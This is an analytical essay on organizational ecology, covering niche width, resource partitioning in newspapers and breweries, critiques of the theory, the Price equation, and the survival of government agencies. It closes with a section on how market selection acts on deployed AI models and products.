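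The mixture therefore has an advantage only if something keeps it balanced. In an animal population, inheritance can do this, because parents of one type can go on producing offspring of the other. Independent restaurants have nothing similar. If a long slump closes all the grills, there won't be another until somebody decides to open one. Freeman and Hannan's reply seems right for independent restaurants, while Herriott's point holds for organizations that can move money between their parts. Hannan and Freeman had described such an organization in 1977. They wrote that a university in effect taxes the departments that are doing well to support the ones that aren't, partly because closing a department and reopening it later is so expensive.

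Freeman and Hannan thought their model would hold for all kinds of organizations. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, doubted this, however well it worked for restaurants. He also pointed out that which kind of organization becomes common depends on founding rates as well as death rates. Freeman and Hannan had found it hard to imagine that entrepreneurs would keep opening specialists in places where specialists die sooner. But people open restaurants for many reasons, and not all of them consider the odds of survival. If 60 specialists open every year and 20% die each year, their number will settle at about 300. If 20 generalists open every year and 10% die each year, their number will settle at about 200. Specialists would then be more common, even though they die at twice the rate.

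### How a few large firms make room for small ones

Carroll proposed a different theory in 1985, *resource partitioning*, for markets with strong economies of scale. A daily newspaper, for example, costs nearly as much to write for 10,000 readers as for 100,000, so the largest paper has the lowest cost per copy.

In such a market, generalists compete for the center, where most of the customers are. When there are many generalists, competition pushes some of them towards the edges, where they can use their size to take customers from specialists. Over time, the weaker generalists close. The few that remain are large and concentrate on the center, leaving the customers at the edges to specialists. As the market becomes more concentrated, the death rate of generalists should therefore rise and that of specialists should fall.

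A simple example shows how much room this can open up for specialists. Suppose readers' tastes run from 0 to 100, with the most readers at 50 and steadily fewer towards either end. Four general newspapers each cover 20 points, and together they span 10 to 90, which leaves 4% of readers for specialists. The largest paper then drives the other three out of business and broadens its coverage to 40 points, from 30 to 70. Now 36% of readers are outside its range.

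Specialists have even more room when customers differ in several ways. A newspaper that suits the middle 80% of readers on politics and, independently, the middle 80% on subject matter suits only 64% on both. Adding a third difference, such as reading level, lowers this to 51%. Specialist newspapers should therefore do better in cities whose readers differ in many ways.

Hannan and Freeman made a related argument about size in 1977. Organizations compete most with others of similar size, so a small local bank competes mainly with other small banks, less with regional ones, and hardly at all with international ones. When very large organizations appear, medium-sized ones struggle, because whatever they do to compete with the large ones makes them more vulnerable to the small ones. The small ones may then be better off than before.

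In both arguments, small organizations can become safer without doing anything. For example, a Polish-language weekly might survive for decades because two big English-language dailies merged, and its editor might mistakenly credit her own judgment.

Carroll tested his theory of resource partitioning on American newspapers. It predicts that as a market becomes more concentrated, generalists become more likely to die and specialists less likely. Singh and Lumsden thought the evidence available by 1990 seemed to support the theory, but they weren't sure how widely it applied. The prediction about specialists is more informative to test. When general newspapers close, the market becomes more concentrated almost by definition, so the deaths of generalists may partly cause the concentration. A fall in the death rate of specialists is harder to explain this way, though another change over the same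 years, such as in the cost of printing, could still be responsible.

### Breweries and authenticity

A few very large companies dominated American brewing by the 1980s, but the number of brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002). That is growth of about 23% a year. Nearly all the newcomers were microbreweries, small firms that care about craftsmanship and taste. The density model described earlier doesn't predict such a revival on its own.

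Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, used resource partitioning to explain the microbrewery revival. They argued that the dominance of the mass producers helped create room for small specialty brewers. Carroll sees the same pattern in airlines, auditing, music recording and newspaper publishing.

Economies of scale make this explanation incomplete. A mass producer could presumably brew a decent amber ale for less than a microbrewery can, say $5 a six-pack instead of $8. If drinkers cared only about taste and price, the mass producer could take over the edge of the market as well as the center.

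Many drinkers also care who made the beer, and how. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan says an authentic identity with local consumers is one of the keys to a small brewer's success. In the example, the microbrewery can survive if enough drinkers will pay at least $3 more for beer from a brewer they regard as genuine. A mass producer can copy the recipe but not the identity. Swaminathan advised successful microbreweries and brewpubs to be cautious about expanding, because a brewery that grows too much may lose its local identity while still being too small to compete on cost.

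A rival explanation is that people's tastes changed. Bart Watson, chief economist of the Brewers Association, a trade group, told Route Fifty's *Craft Beer Is the Strangest, Happiest Economic Story in America* (2018) that consumer demand drove the craft-beer movement. This is compatible with resource partitioning, which also needs customers who want something other than the mass product, but adds that concentration creates the opportunity for specialists. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing regions where tastes changed in the same way but the mass market differed in concentration. If changing tastes were the full explanation, small breweries should have multiplied equally in all of them.

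The boom continued well after Carroll and Swaminathan's study. Brewing jobs in Illinois and Idaho increased tenfold between 2006 and 2016, and a Bureau of Labor Statistics economist told Route Fifty that 2016 was probably the best year for brewery job creation in American history. This growth doesn't show that small breweries had become less likely to die, because jobs can multiply while many breweries close, as long as others open or expand fast enough. The edge of the market can also fill up. A new microbrewery in a town that already has nine competes more with them than with the mass producers.

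### Where the two theories disagree

Freeman and Hannan's theory is about conditions that change over time, while Carroll's is about customers who differ from one another at the same time. In the seaside town, the grill's score doesn't depend on how many diners there are, but in Carroll's theory a specialist's chances depend heavily on what the generalists do. Carroll's theory also allows large generalists and small specialists to survive side by side indefinitely.

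The word "generalist" also means different things in different theories. A diner with a long menu is a generalist even if it has only five employees. A mass brewer that makes little besides one pale lager is also a generalist, because the lager appeals to so many people. In *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, Carroll and Kovács treat width and size as separate influences on survival. In their account, a wide niche is a handicap, and large size is an advantage because it lowers costs. Where both effects are strong, an organization has to be either focused or large to survive, which produces the divided market that Carroll's theory predicts. Where economies of scale are weak, as they probably are for independent restaurants, there is less reason to expect this division.

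The theories can make opposite predictions about the same market. Suppose three companies dominate a country's beer market, where demand swings widely and each swing lasts several years. Freeman and Hannan's theory predicts that selection will favour generalists, because the swings are large and long, while Carroll's predicts that it will favour specialists, because the market is concentrated. Researchers could test this by comparing the death rates of specialist brewers there with those in equally concentrated markets where demand is steady.

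Concentration doesn't always make room for specialists. Boone, van Witteloostuijn and Carroll (2002), in *Resource Distributions and Market Partitioning*, studied Dutch daily newspapers from 1968 to 1994 to find out why some markets become concentrated. They argued that large generalists become more dominant when the resources they depend on, such as readers, are more alike and more concentrated. But if readers are alike, few will want anything unusual. In the newspaper example, if every reader's taste fell between 40 and 60, the surviving daily would suit them all, leaving no room for specialists however concentrated the market became.

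Carroll's theory also assumes that the losing generalists close. If they can move to the edge of the market instead, they may take the customers that specialists would have had. Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001), in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning*, therefore examined how crowding at the center of the market affected both firm deaths and changes in niche width among French, German and British car makers. They note that firms with wide niches spread their risks and benefit from economies of scale, but also face intense competition. Crowding at the center can lead to patterns other than partitioning. For example, a car maker losing the family-car market might turn to sports cars and compete with the small firms already making them. The more easily generalists can make such moves, the less specialists gain when the center becomes crowded.

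## Is organizational ecology sound as a theory?

Organizational ecologists usually take as given the market in which specialists and generalists compete. Some critics have asked who made the market that way, and others doubt that ideas from biology apply to organizations at all.

### Does the theory hide power?

In 1986 the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that a theory in which environments select organizations leaves out power. A giant corporation can lobby for laws and put pressure on its suppliers, so it partly makes the environment that is supposed to select it.

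Suppose a country's largest brewer persuades the legislature to charge every brewery a $50,000 license fee, and the yearly death rate of small breweries rises from 10% to 15%. An ecologist would be right to report that selection now favors large breweries, but readers might blame impersonal competition for closures that one company arranged. That worry is reasonable given the scholars with whom ecologists are associated. Astley and Van de Ven group them with the historian Alfred Chandler and the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought big business prevailed because it was efficient and not because it had amassed market power.

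Perrow and others also complained that ecologists study only trivial organizations. Singh and Lumsden answer that several studies include large ones, and that more than 100 companies had left the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies in the previous five years. This isn't very convincing, because many of those companies had merged or shrunk, and a company may have had plenty of influence before it left the list. Singh and Lumsden accept that selection probably matters less for very large organizations.

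A better reply is that ecologists can include politics in their models. William Barnett and Glenn Carroll did this in a 1989 study of American telephone companies between 1902 and 1942. Large and small companies benefited from one another's presence until the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, in which AT&T, the dominant company, accepted limits on buying its rivals. After that, they competed. According to Singh and Lumsden, a measure meant to restrain one company unintentionally increased competition among the others.

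This shows that ecological methods can measure how a political decision affects other organizations, but they don't explain why AT&T accepted the deal or what it got in return. Perrow's objection therefore doesn't refute the findings about death rates, but it shows that they are only part of the explanation, especially in industries with one or two very large firms.

### Does it deny that managers matter?

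Astley and Van de Ven called the manager's role in this theory inactive and said it might be symbolic at most. In the theory, an organization either happens to fit its surroundings or fails.

Singh and Lumsden call the charge of determinism "simply wrong". They point out that ecologists recognize many causes of death and work with probabilities, so even a badly suited organization may last a long time. But neither point gives managers a role in whether it survives. An organization with a 20% chance of dying each year has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years, and it may do so purely by luck.

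Their other argument is better. A death rate describes a population and a decision belongs to one organization, so both can be real. Hannan and Freeman also thought an organization's environment was mostly other organizations, so its effects partly reflect what other managers do. Bakeries in a town might close at a high rate because one owner is extremely good at her job.

However, many ecologists also claim that populations change mainly through foundings and deaths, which does compete with the adaptation position and could be false. Singh and Lumsden concede some merit in the criticism that ecologists paid too little attention to change within organizations. The mixed results for charities and airlines suggest that the claim holds for some populations but not others. The claim is therefore open to empirical dispute, which is a smaller problem than if the theory ruled out managers' influence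 from the start.

### Can organizations be born and die?

The sociologist Ruth Young argued in 1988 that ecologists had no workable definitions of birth, death or species for organizations. If a brewery changes its name, owner and town in the same year, it is hard to say whether it has moved or has died and been replaced by a new one. Freeman and Hannan published a rebuttal in 1989, and the exchange continued that year.

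Singh and Lumsden (1990) doubted that any one definition of organizational birth and death could work in every setting. They thought critics should ask whether each study had defined births and deaths sensibly for the organizations in it. One option is to count an organization as born when it becomes a legal entity, able to take on obligations and be liable for them, and as dead when it stops being one.

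This option also has problems. If a baker closes one company and opens another to escape his debts, this counts as a death and a birth, even though he still uses the same ovens. A company can also exist legally for years after its last employee has left. Some cases like these can be acceptable if they are rare and researchers apply one rule throughout.

Young's objection is more serious when researchers compare populations, because the end of a union and the end of a restaurant may be quite different events. Researchers can partly address this by repeating the analysis with another definition of organizational death. In Hannan's study of unions, for example, the risks of disbanding and of merger both fell with age, so the conclusion didn't depend on whether a merger counted as a death.

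### Is "survival of the fittest" circular?

People compared firms to organisms long before organizational ecology existed. Van der Linden writes in *Labour History and Organizational Ecology* that the economist Alfred Marshall thought competition multiplied the organizations "best fitted to derive benefit from their environment".

A familiar complaint about statements like this is that they are circular. If our only sign that a brewery was fit is that it survived, then "the fit survive" means that survivors survive, and no evidence could count against it.

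Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a feature first and then seeing which organizations die. Suppose they record how often each of 200 breweries delivers on time in 2020, and predict that the punctual ones will die at a lower rate over the next five years. If both groups die at the same rate, the prediction is wrong. Singh and Lumsden list several features that researchers have linked to later deaths in this way, including an organization's initial size, the economic and political conditions at its founding, and whether it had gained outside legitimacy.

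Fitness in such a study is an organization's chance of surviving, not whether it actually survives. If lightning burns down one of two identical breweries, the two were still equally fit.

Even with old measurements, researchers need to choose the feature and the direction of its effect before looking at which organizations died. If they instead compare survivors and non-survivors on 20 independent features that have no effect on survival, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level. They could then claim that this feature had made the survivors fit.

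The complaint therefore fails against most studies of death rates, but it has more force against the 1984 theory. That theory holds that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations, but many of its tests use age and size, which are much easier to measure. If a researcher finds that old organizations die less often and infers that they must be more reliable, the reasoning is again close to circular. The punctuality study would avoid this because it measures reliability directly.

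### Do organizations inherit anything?

In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, Reydon and Scholz (2014) defend their 2009 claim that organizational ecology isn't a Darwinian theory, because the populations it studies can't evolve the way biological populations do.

Organizational ecologists define a population as a set of organizations with the same form. Evolutionary biologists define it as a group of organisms connected by mating and descent, which don't have to share any particular feature. A lineage can therefore change almost beyond recognition, as it did when whales evolved from land animals with legs. Under the ecologists' definition, though, a brewery that stops making beer leaves the population of breweries. A population defined by a feature can't evolve out of that feature, and its members can vary only in ways the definition leaves open.

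Reydon and Scholz also argue that descent has two effects in biology that nothing produces in a set of breweries. It makes later generations resemble the successful members of earlier ones, and it keeps out most outside genes, so a useful novelty can become common before outsiders dilute it. But people from any industry can open a brewery, and a clever delivery schedule might spread to bakeries as easily as to other breweries. In Reydon and Scholz's view, successful organizations do not have offspring that closely resemble them, or any offspring at all.

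Hannan and Freeman had conceded much of this. They wrote that information about an organization's structure doesn't pass from parent to offspring, and that an organization often has no clear parent. They added that an organization might live forever and could then contribute to future generations just by persisting.

### Routines as genes

Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, agrees that organizational ecologists shouldn't define populations as sets. But she thinks their theory is only incomplete and needs an account of inheritance. She takes one from the philosopher David Hull, who separated two roles in evolution. A *replicator* passes on its structure largely intact through repeated copying, as a gene does. An *interactor* interacts as a whole with its environment, as an organism does, and its success or failure affects which replicators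 get copied.

In Dollimore's account, routines and the knowledge they contain are the replicators, and organizations are the interactors. Suppose one brewery works out a better way to clean its tanks. It loses fewer batches than its rivals, so it survives and grows, and some of its brewers later open breweries where they clean the tanks the same way. The routine has become more common because the brewery that used it did well.

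Organizations can also pass on what they have learned, which organisms can't do through their genes. If a hospital reorganizes its emergency room in 2020, a hospital that opens in 2025 can start with the improved plan. Dollimore concludes that adaptation and selection work together, since managers' changes supply new routines and selection affects which ones last. This makes the sharp choice Hannan and Freeman posed between the two look misguided.

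Reydon and Scholz accept that routines might be replicators, but they object to treating organizations as interactors. In biology, an organism with useful genes leaves more offspring that carry those genes. If a successful brewery doesn't produce more breweries like itself, its routines can't spread this way, even if other organizations sometimes copy them.

Their article appeared online in 2013, and later that year Dollimore (2013) replied in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* with examples of organizations that do seem to reproduce. *Spin-offs* are new firms that start as a division of an existing firm or are founded by its former employees. In the hard disk drive industry, the know-how that spin-offs inherited from their parent firms affected their survival. Franchised restaurants copy a proven formula as exactly as possible. She also suggests that mergers are a form of mating.

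The last two examples are doubtful. The head office of a restaurant chain decides how many outlets to open, so a new outlet looks more like growth of the chain than the offspring of a particular restaurant. A merger is hard to count as reproduction because it usually leaves one company where there had been two.

Spin-offs are a much better case, but Darwinian selection also requires thriving parents to leave more offspring than failing ones, and it is unclear whether they do. Employees might found spin-offs because a thriving firm has taught them a lot, or because a collapsing firm is about to lay them off. If most spin-offs came from collapsing firms, bad routines could spread because they were bad. To settle this, researchers would have to compare how many spin-offs each firm produced with how well the firm was doing.

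Dollimore also notes that biologists have trouble drawing the boundaries of populations. Some organisms reproduce without mating, and some populations are in the middle of splitting into two species, yet biologists still have a theory of evolution. This is a fair reply to Young's complaint about species, but less helpful against Reydon and Scholz, because even organisms that don't mate have offspring that resemble them.

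Dollimore seems right that organizations could in principle evolve in Darwin's sense, but Reydon and Scholz are also right that ecologists have to show that they do. The answer probably differs between industries. Inheritance may be strong among disk drive makers, whose founders often come from older firms, and weak among restaurants whose founders have no experience of the trade.

### What selection can't do without inheritance

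Animal and plant breeders use a simple equation to predict how much one generation will differ from the last:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, h² is the share of that advantage their offspring inherit, and R is the improvement in the next generation. Suppose the average brewery delivers 80% of its orders on time, and the breweries that last long enough to serve as models average 90%, so S is 10 points. If new breweries inherit 30% of that advantage, they will average 83%. If they inherit none of it, every new generation will average 80%, no matter how many unpunctual breweries fail.

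Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen call selection by survival alone *subset selection* and selection by copying *successor selection*. Dollimore classifies the selection in Hannan and Freeman's theory as subset selection, which eventually stops because it uses up the differences between members.

Copying matters most for anything that needs many parts. Suppose a brewery needs ten separate procedures to be nearly indestructible, and each founder has a 10% chance of hitting on each one. Out of 1,000 new breweries, the best will probably have five of the procedures. Out of a million, the best will probably have seven. Getting one with all ten would take about ten billion foundings on average.

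Now suppose each brewery in a new generation of 1,000 copies every procedure of the best brewery so far, and has a 10% chance of finding each one that is missing. The best brewery in the second generation will probably have eight procedures, and some brewery in the third will almost certainly have all ten. Copying reduces the number of foundings needed from ten billion to about 3,000.

This works only if founders can tell which brewery is best and copy it accurately. If each procedure had a 50% chance of getting lost in copying, only one newcomer in 256 would keep all eight procedures of the brewery it copied. It also works only if each procedure helps on its own. If the first nine were useless without the tenth, nobody could tell from a brewery's success that it already had nine of them.

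If Reydon and Scholz are right, ecologists can keep most of their findings about death rates. The effects of age, size, density and niche width don't depend on whether organizations have offspring, and neither does the claim that deaths can leave a population full of inert organizations. But because deaths can only reduce the number of kinds of organizations, the theory would no longer explain why there are so many, which is the question Hannan and Freeman began with in 1977.

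Organizational ecology would also need another mechanism, possibly learning within a single organization, to explain organizations that work extremely well. A hospital that stays open for 150 years can acquire all ten of its procedures one at a time, as its staff try things and keep the ones that work, without having a parent or offspring organization.

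## How can selection be told apart from striving?

Procedures across a population of hospitals can improve because individual hospitals learn or because the worst ones close. If researchers know what each organization was like at the start and at the end, they can work out how much of the change came from closures and how much from change within the survivors, but it is harder to find out whether anyone was trying to survive.

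### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. For a population without newcomers, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is a feature, such as reliability, and z̄ is its average. An organization has w = 1 if it survives and w = 0 if it dies, so w̄ is the share that survive. Δz is the change in a survivor's z. The first term is positive if organizations with more of the feature survive more often. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2012) describes this term as an abstract expression of natural selection, and the second term as covering every other process.

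Suppose that 50 of 100 organizations are reliable (z = 1) and 50 are not (z = 0). In one year 90% of the reliable ones survive and 60% of the others, which leaves 45 and 30. The reliable share has risen from 50% to 45/75, or 60%, although no organization has changed. If a tenth of the unreliable survivors then reform, 48 of the 75 are reliable, or 64%. In the equation, the two parts are:

Selection: (0.45 − 0.75 × 0.5)/0.75 = 0.10

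Change within survivors: 0.03/0.75 = 0.04

Selection therefore accounts for 10 of the 14 percentage points. The effect of newcomers has to be calculated as a separate term. If 25 new organizations replace the ones that died and only 12 of them are reliable, the share of reliable organizations falls to 60%.

The equation is true by arithmetic, whatever caused the deaths. The selection part would still be 10 points if reliability did nothing for survival and the reliable organizations just happened to be in richer towns. Neither part measures striving. The reliable organizations may have survived because their managers fought hard for them, and the three that reformed may have acted only because a regulator forced them to.

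### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists do a similar calculation for industries. The feature they measure is productivity, or output for a given amount of input, and they give larger producers more weight.

For example, suppose two bakeries each have half of a town's business. One bakes 10 loaves per hour of work and the other 8, so the average is 9. The first then improves to 12 loaves and its share grows to 60%, while the other stays at 8. The average rises by 1.4 loaves, to 10.4. The improvement at the old market shares accounts for 1.0 of the increase, and the shift in shares at the old productivity accounts for 0.2. The remaining 0.2 arises because the bakery that improved also grew, and there is no obvious way to divide it between selection and change within firms.

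This leftover part can be large. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan analyzed American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987. Change within continuing plants accounted for about half of productivity growth when they kept the leftover part separate, and about two-thirds when they used a method that shares it out. Entry and exit accounted for about a quarter with either method.

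*The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* found that in American retail, by contrast, nearly all of the productivity growth in the 1990s came from new stores replacing much less productive ones. Among single-plant manufacturers in Britain, surviving firms had almost no productivity growth between 1980 and 1992, so entry and exit produced virtually all of the group's gains.

The split also depends on when researchers look and for how long. Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, applied the same method to factories in Chile and Korea and found that entry and exit contributed a larger share of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos Before Order*, explore the hypothesis that innovation first brings a surge of start-ups, then a period of experiments in which productivity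 varies widely, and finally a shakeout that raises productivity. If that hypothesis is right, a study that ended during the experiments would show much less benefit from selection than one that continued through the shakeout.

Entry and exit also matter more over longer periods. Foster and colleagues attribute this to both selection and learning. In a comparison of 1977 with 1987, a plant that opened in 1978 and improved for nine years counts entirely as entry, so the entry figure includes some adaptation.

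Selection is even harder to tell apart from striving in firms with several plants. About half of the productivity growth among such firms in Britain came from closing poor plants and opening better ones. This looks like selection in plant-level data, but managers at head office probably compared the plants and decided which to close. The firm adapts through selection among its plants, like the restaurant chain that shuts its weakest branches.

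Andersen and Holm, who apply Price's equation to firms, add that productivity results from underlying characteristics, which needn't improve as steadily as productivity. To learn whether selection favors inertia, for instance, researchers would have to measure inertia itself.

### Do government agencies ever die?

Government agencies are useful for studying persistence because they don't have to make a profit. If they last much longer than firms, it can't be because they satisfied a market.

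Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the organizations in the US federal executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 he listed for 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. The other 27, or 15%, had gone, which is about 0.3% a year.

This method misses any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, identified 63 federal organizations created in the first years of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, from 1933 to 1936. More than half were gone within 12 years, so they existed at neither of Kaufman's dates. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman acknowledged that his choice of organizations was heavily biased towards continuity.

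Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by following every agency that began between 1946 and 1997 and was listed in the government's official manual, except advisory bodies and a few other types. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59%, although the article gives 62%) had ended by the end of 1997. His data cover about 6,500 agency-years, so the death rate was around 3.9% a year, more than ten times the rate implied by Kaufman's figures. It is still well below the 9.4% for British businesses in 2025, though the two counts define death differently.

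Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reviewed 33 studies of organizational death and concluded, surprisingly, that average death rates were highest in the public sector, specifically in the American federal government. But she calculated yearly rates by dividing the share of organizations that died by the length of the study, which ignores how long each organization was at risk. This method gives only about 1.1% a year for a later version of Lewis's data, and it could easily change the ranking of the sectors.

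Many of the agencies Lewis counted as terminated also continued in some form. He counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name and location and its functions changed, even if the staff and some of the work continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Kaufman and Lewis therefore disagree more about whether government organizations last than about whether their activities do.

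### Who keeps an agency going

Lewis argues that the coalition that created an agency keeps protecting it, while its opponents wait for a chance to close it. Agencies' death rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and the House of Representatives, since an agency's supporters were then less likely to control either.

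Agencies created by law died at about half the rate of those created by executive action, partly because closing them requires another law. Closures therefore raise the share of agencies created by law, so a population of agencies can undergo selection without a market. The survivors may be no better at their work than the agencies that closed.

An agency can also last because closing it is costly and hard to reverse. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians therefore hesitate to close an agency while they gradually learn whether it is any good. The risk of closure peaks about five years after the agency begins. A mediocre agency could survive this way without doing anything to defend itself.

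Outside supporters, rather than staff, may defend an organization. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four federal agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Three closed, and the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes its survival partly to the lively network of outside groups around it. If that is right, many of the people striving to save the agency didn't work there.

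Founders do not always protect the organizations they create. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83% of the New Deal closures took place, so the party that founded these organizations also ended most of them. Many existed to deal with an emergency, and the eight relief organizations lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Their supporters seem to have wanted the work done more than they wanted the organizations to last.

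### Permanently failing organizations

A firm can also survive for years without doing well. In their 1989 book *Permanently Failing Organizations*, the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker argued that an organization's performance and its persistence have different causes, because different people care about them. Owners mostly want good performance. Workers, suppliers and the local community often depend on the organization's existence and may prefer a struggling one to none.

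Imagine a paper mill that employs 600 people in a town of 5,000. When it starts losing money, the owners want to close it. The union accepts lower wages, the town cancels the mill's property tax, and a senator finds it a government contract. These measures keep the mill open, but nobody has the money or authority to replace its old machines, so it goes on losing money. The mill is permanently failing as long as the people who depend on it can prevent its closure but can't make it profitable.

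An economist could reply that the mill passes a market test because people are willing to cover its losses. But if any source of support counts as passing, survival no longer shows that a firm is efficient. An ecologist could likewise say that selection favors organizations with many dependents, which researchers could test by counting dependents before they know which organizations survive.

The mill's workers and the senator both try to keep the mill open, but only the workers belong to it. If the senator makes most of the effort, the mill persists because of striving on its behalf and hardly strives itself. To tell the mill's own striving from striving on its behalf, researchers need to know what the workers and the senator each did, and roughly what would have happened without each of their efforts.

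### Selection for striving

Selection can favor organizations that strive, so the two need not be rival explanations. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms work hard at staying alive. They keep large reserves, court politicians and watch for threats, and 95% of them survive each year. The other 50 make no such effort, and 85% survive each year. After ten years about 30 of the first group and 10 of the second remain, so three-quarters of the survivors are strivers.

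Most of the old firms are strivers because selection removed more of the others. A particular old firm may well have survived because its managers worked at it, and the two explanations are compatible. In the Price equation, the whole increase in the share of strivers counts as selection, because no firm changed.

This assumes that striving works, and it may not. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011 and recorded changes in their stated missions. Agencies that changed their missions in the year or two before Congress passed a law affecting them were four to seven times as likely to close. Those that changed their missions afterwards seemed safer, while leaving the mission alone had no clear effect. If the early changes were attempts to survive, they seem to have backfired, perhaps by drawing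 attention to the agency.

These estimates rest on few cases. About 1% of the agency-years, or roughly 50, had changes made a year before a law, and one would normally expect about one closure in that many agency-years. Officials may also have changed the mission because they knew Congress was unhappy with them, much as troubled charities look for new sponsors.

Striving can also weaken selection. In the earlier example, 90% of reliable organizations and 60% of unreliable ones survived the year. If the unreliable ones lobby for a subsidy that raises their survival to 85%, the reliable share rises from 50% to 51.4% instead of 60%. A slightly larger subsidy would eliminate selection for reliability. A population could therefore be full of unreliable organizations because past selection favored skill at lobbying, which now protects them from selection on any other trait.

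### Observations that could separate them

Researchers can start by looking at organizations when they are new. If 30% of breweries open with six months' savings and 60% of ten-year-old breweries have that much, either selection or saving after opening could explain the difference, and following individual breweries would show which. If 60% already have the savings on opening day, selection among those breweries can't explain it, though their founders might have copied older breweries that had survived. The best organizations to study are therefore the first generation of a new form, which have no earlier survivors of their own kind to copy.

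Another sign of striving is continued effort after the original goal has gone. Customers who value a reliable service give an organization no reason to look for a new purpose once they stop needing that service. The March of Dimes looked for one after the polio vaccine, and the Federal Energy Administration apparently did too. The agency began in rudimentary form in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and was meant to regulate fuel for a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained that it had become "a standing army", with a new aim of making the country independent of imported fuel.

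This agency was too young for generations of selection to have shaped it, so striving by its officials is a more likely explanation. But they had probably learned how to defend an agency while working in older ones, and some may sincerely have thought another embargo was coming. The effort didn't save the agency for long. In 1977 Congress moved its functions into the new Department of Energy, so by Lewis's definition it died young, although much of its work continued.

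The timing of effort can also help tell the two apart. An organization that strives should lobby harder when someone threatens to close it and relax when the threat passes, while an inert one should behave much the same throughout. Boin and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Katharine Dommett and Chris Skelcher of British agencies facing abolition, which found that the agencies' defense strategies made a difference, and this is much more direct evidence of striving than a long life.

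What an organization gives up to survive is even more revealing. Suppose a small cancer charity could hand its money to a larger one that would fund twice as much research with it. If its trustees care only about research, they should do so and close the charity. If they instead spend more on fundraising to stay independent, they are probably trying to preserve the charity for its own sake. But they might distrust the larger charity's figures, which could be checked by finding out whether they would accept the same figures when choosing where to send a grant.

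All these tests have to include organizations that tried to survive and died. A falling death rate isn't enough to show that striving helped, since the random-walk model produces one even if nobody learns anything. Records of what people did, like those Yang and Aldrich used to study founders' efforts, are better evidence. If strivers die as often as organizations that make no special effort, striving isn't why the survivors survived, even if it is common among them.

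## What does the market select among deployed AI products?

People who study old unions or newspapers have to work out from directories and archives when each one closed. AI developers publish their products' closing dates in advance, so it is easy to measure how long the products last. It is harder to decide what counts as a member of the population.

### What gets copied and what dies

Many AI products run on a *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies or computer code. It consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers usually sell access to a fixed set of weights as a *dated version*. Other companies' software sends requests to that version through an *API*, a connection between two programs, and adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions such as "You help customers of a furniture store". Market selection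 could act on any of these.

| Unit | What others can copy | When it dies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, exactly | Nobody has a copy any more |
| Dated version | Training methods and data, for the next version | The developer stops answering requests |
| System prompt | The text, often with changes | Nobody uses it |
| Product | Features and design | The owner withdraws it |
| Firm | Staff, methods and plans, loosely | It closes or merges |

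The same event can be a death for one unit but not for another. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, that version died. But according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models public again. A furniture chatbot that used Opus 4 could also continue by switching to a newer model.

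Running exact copies of a model on 10,000 computers is more like a restaurant chain opening branches than an organism having offspring. The nearest thing to descent is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers fine-tuned from it, which ends that line of descent.

Lines of models can last longer when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and release the result. As with spin-offs, this is selection by copying only if successful models leave more descendants that resemble them, which usage counts can't show.

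### Buyers change models faster than developers

OpenRouter lets customers use many developers' models through one connection. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* used OpenRouter's spending records to measure how many of the top ten models and top ten developers were still in the top ten some weeks later.

| Weeks later | Models still in the top ten | Developers still in the top ten |
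|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 92% |
| 8 | 50% | 87% |
| 12 | 35% | 80% |

Competition therefore seems to sort models much faster than it sorts developers. Part of the gap arises because there are fewer developers than models, so it is easier for a developer to stay in the top ten. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily. Even so, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 36% of applications used more than one model in the latest month.

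The ranking could change because existing customers switch or because new customers choose newer models. Existing customers leave quickly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, grouped customers by the month they started using a model. Even in two of the most loyal groups, the early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, only about 40% were still active in the fifth month, and later groups left faster.

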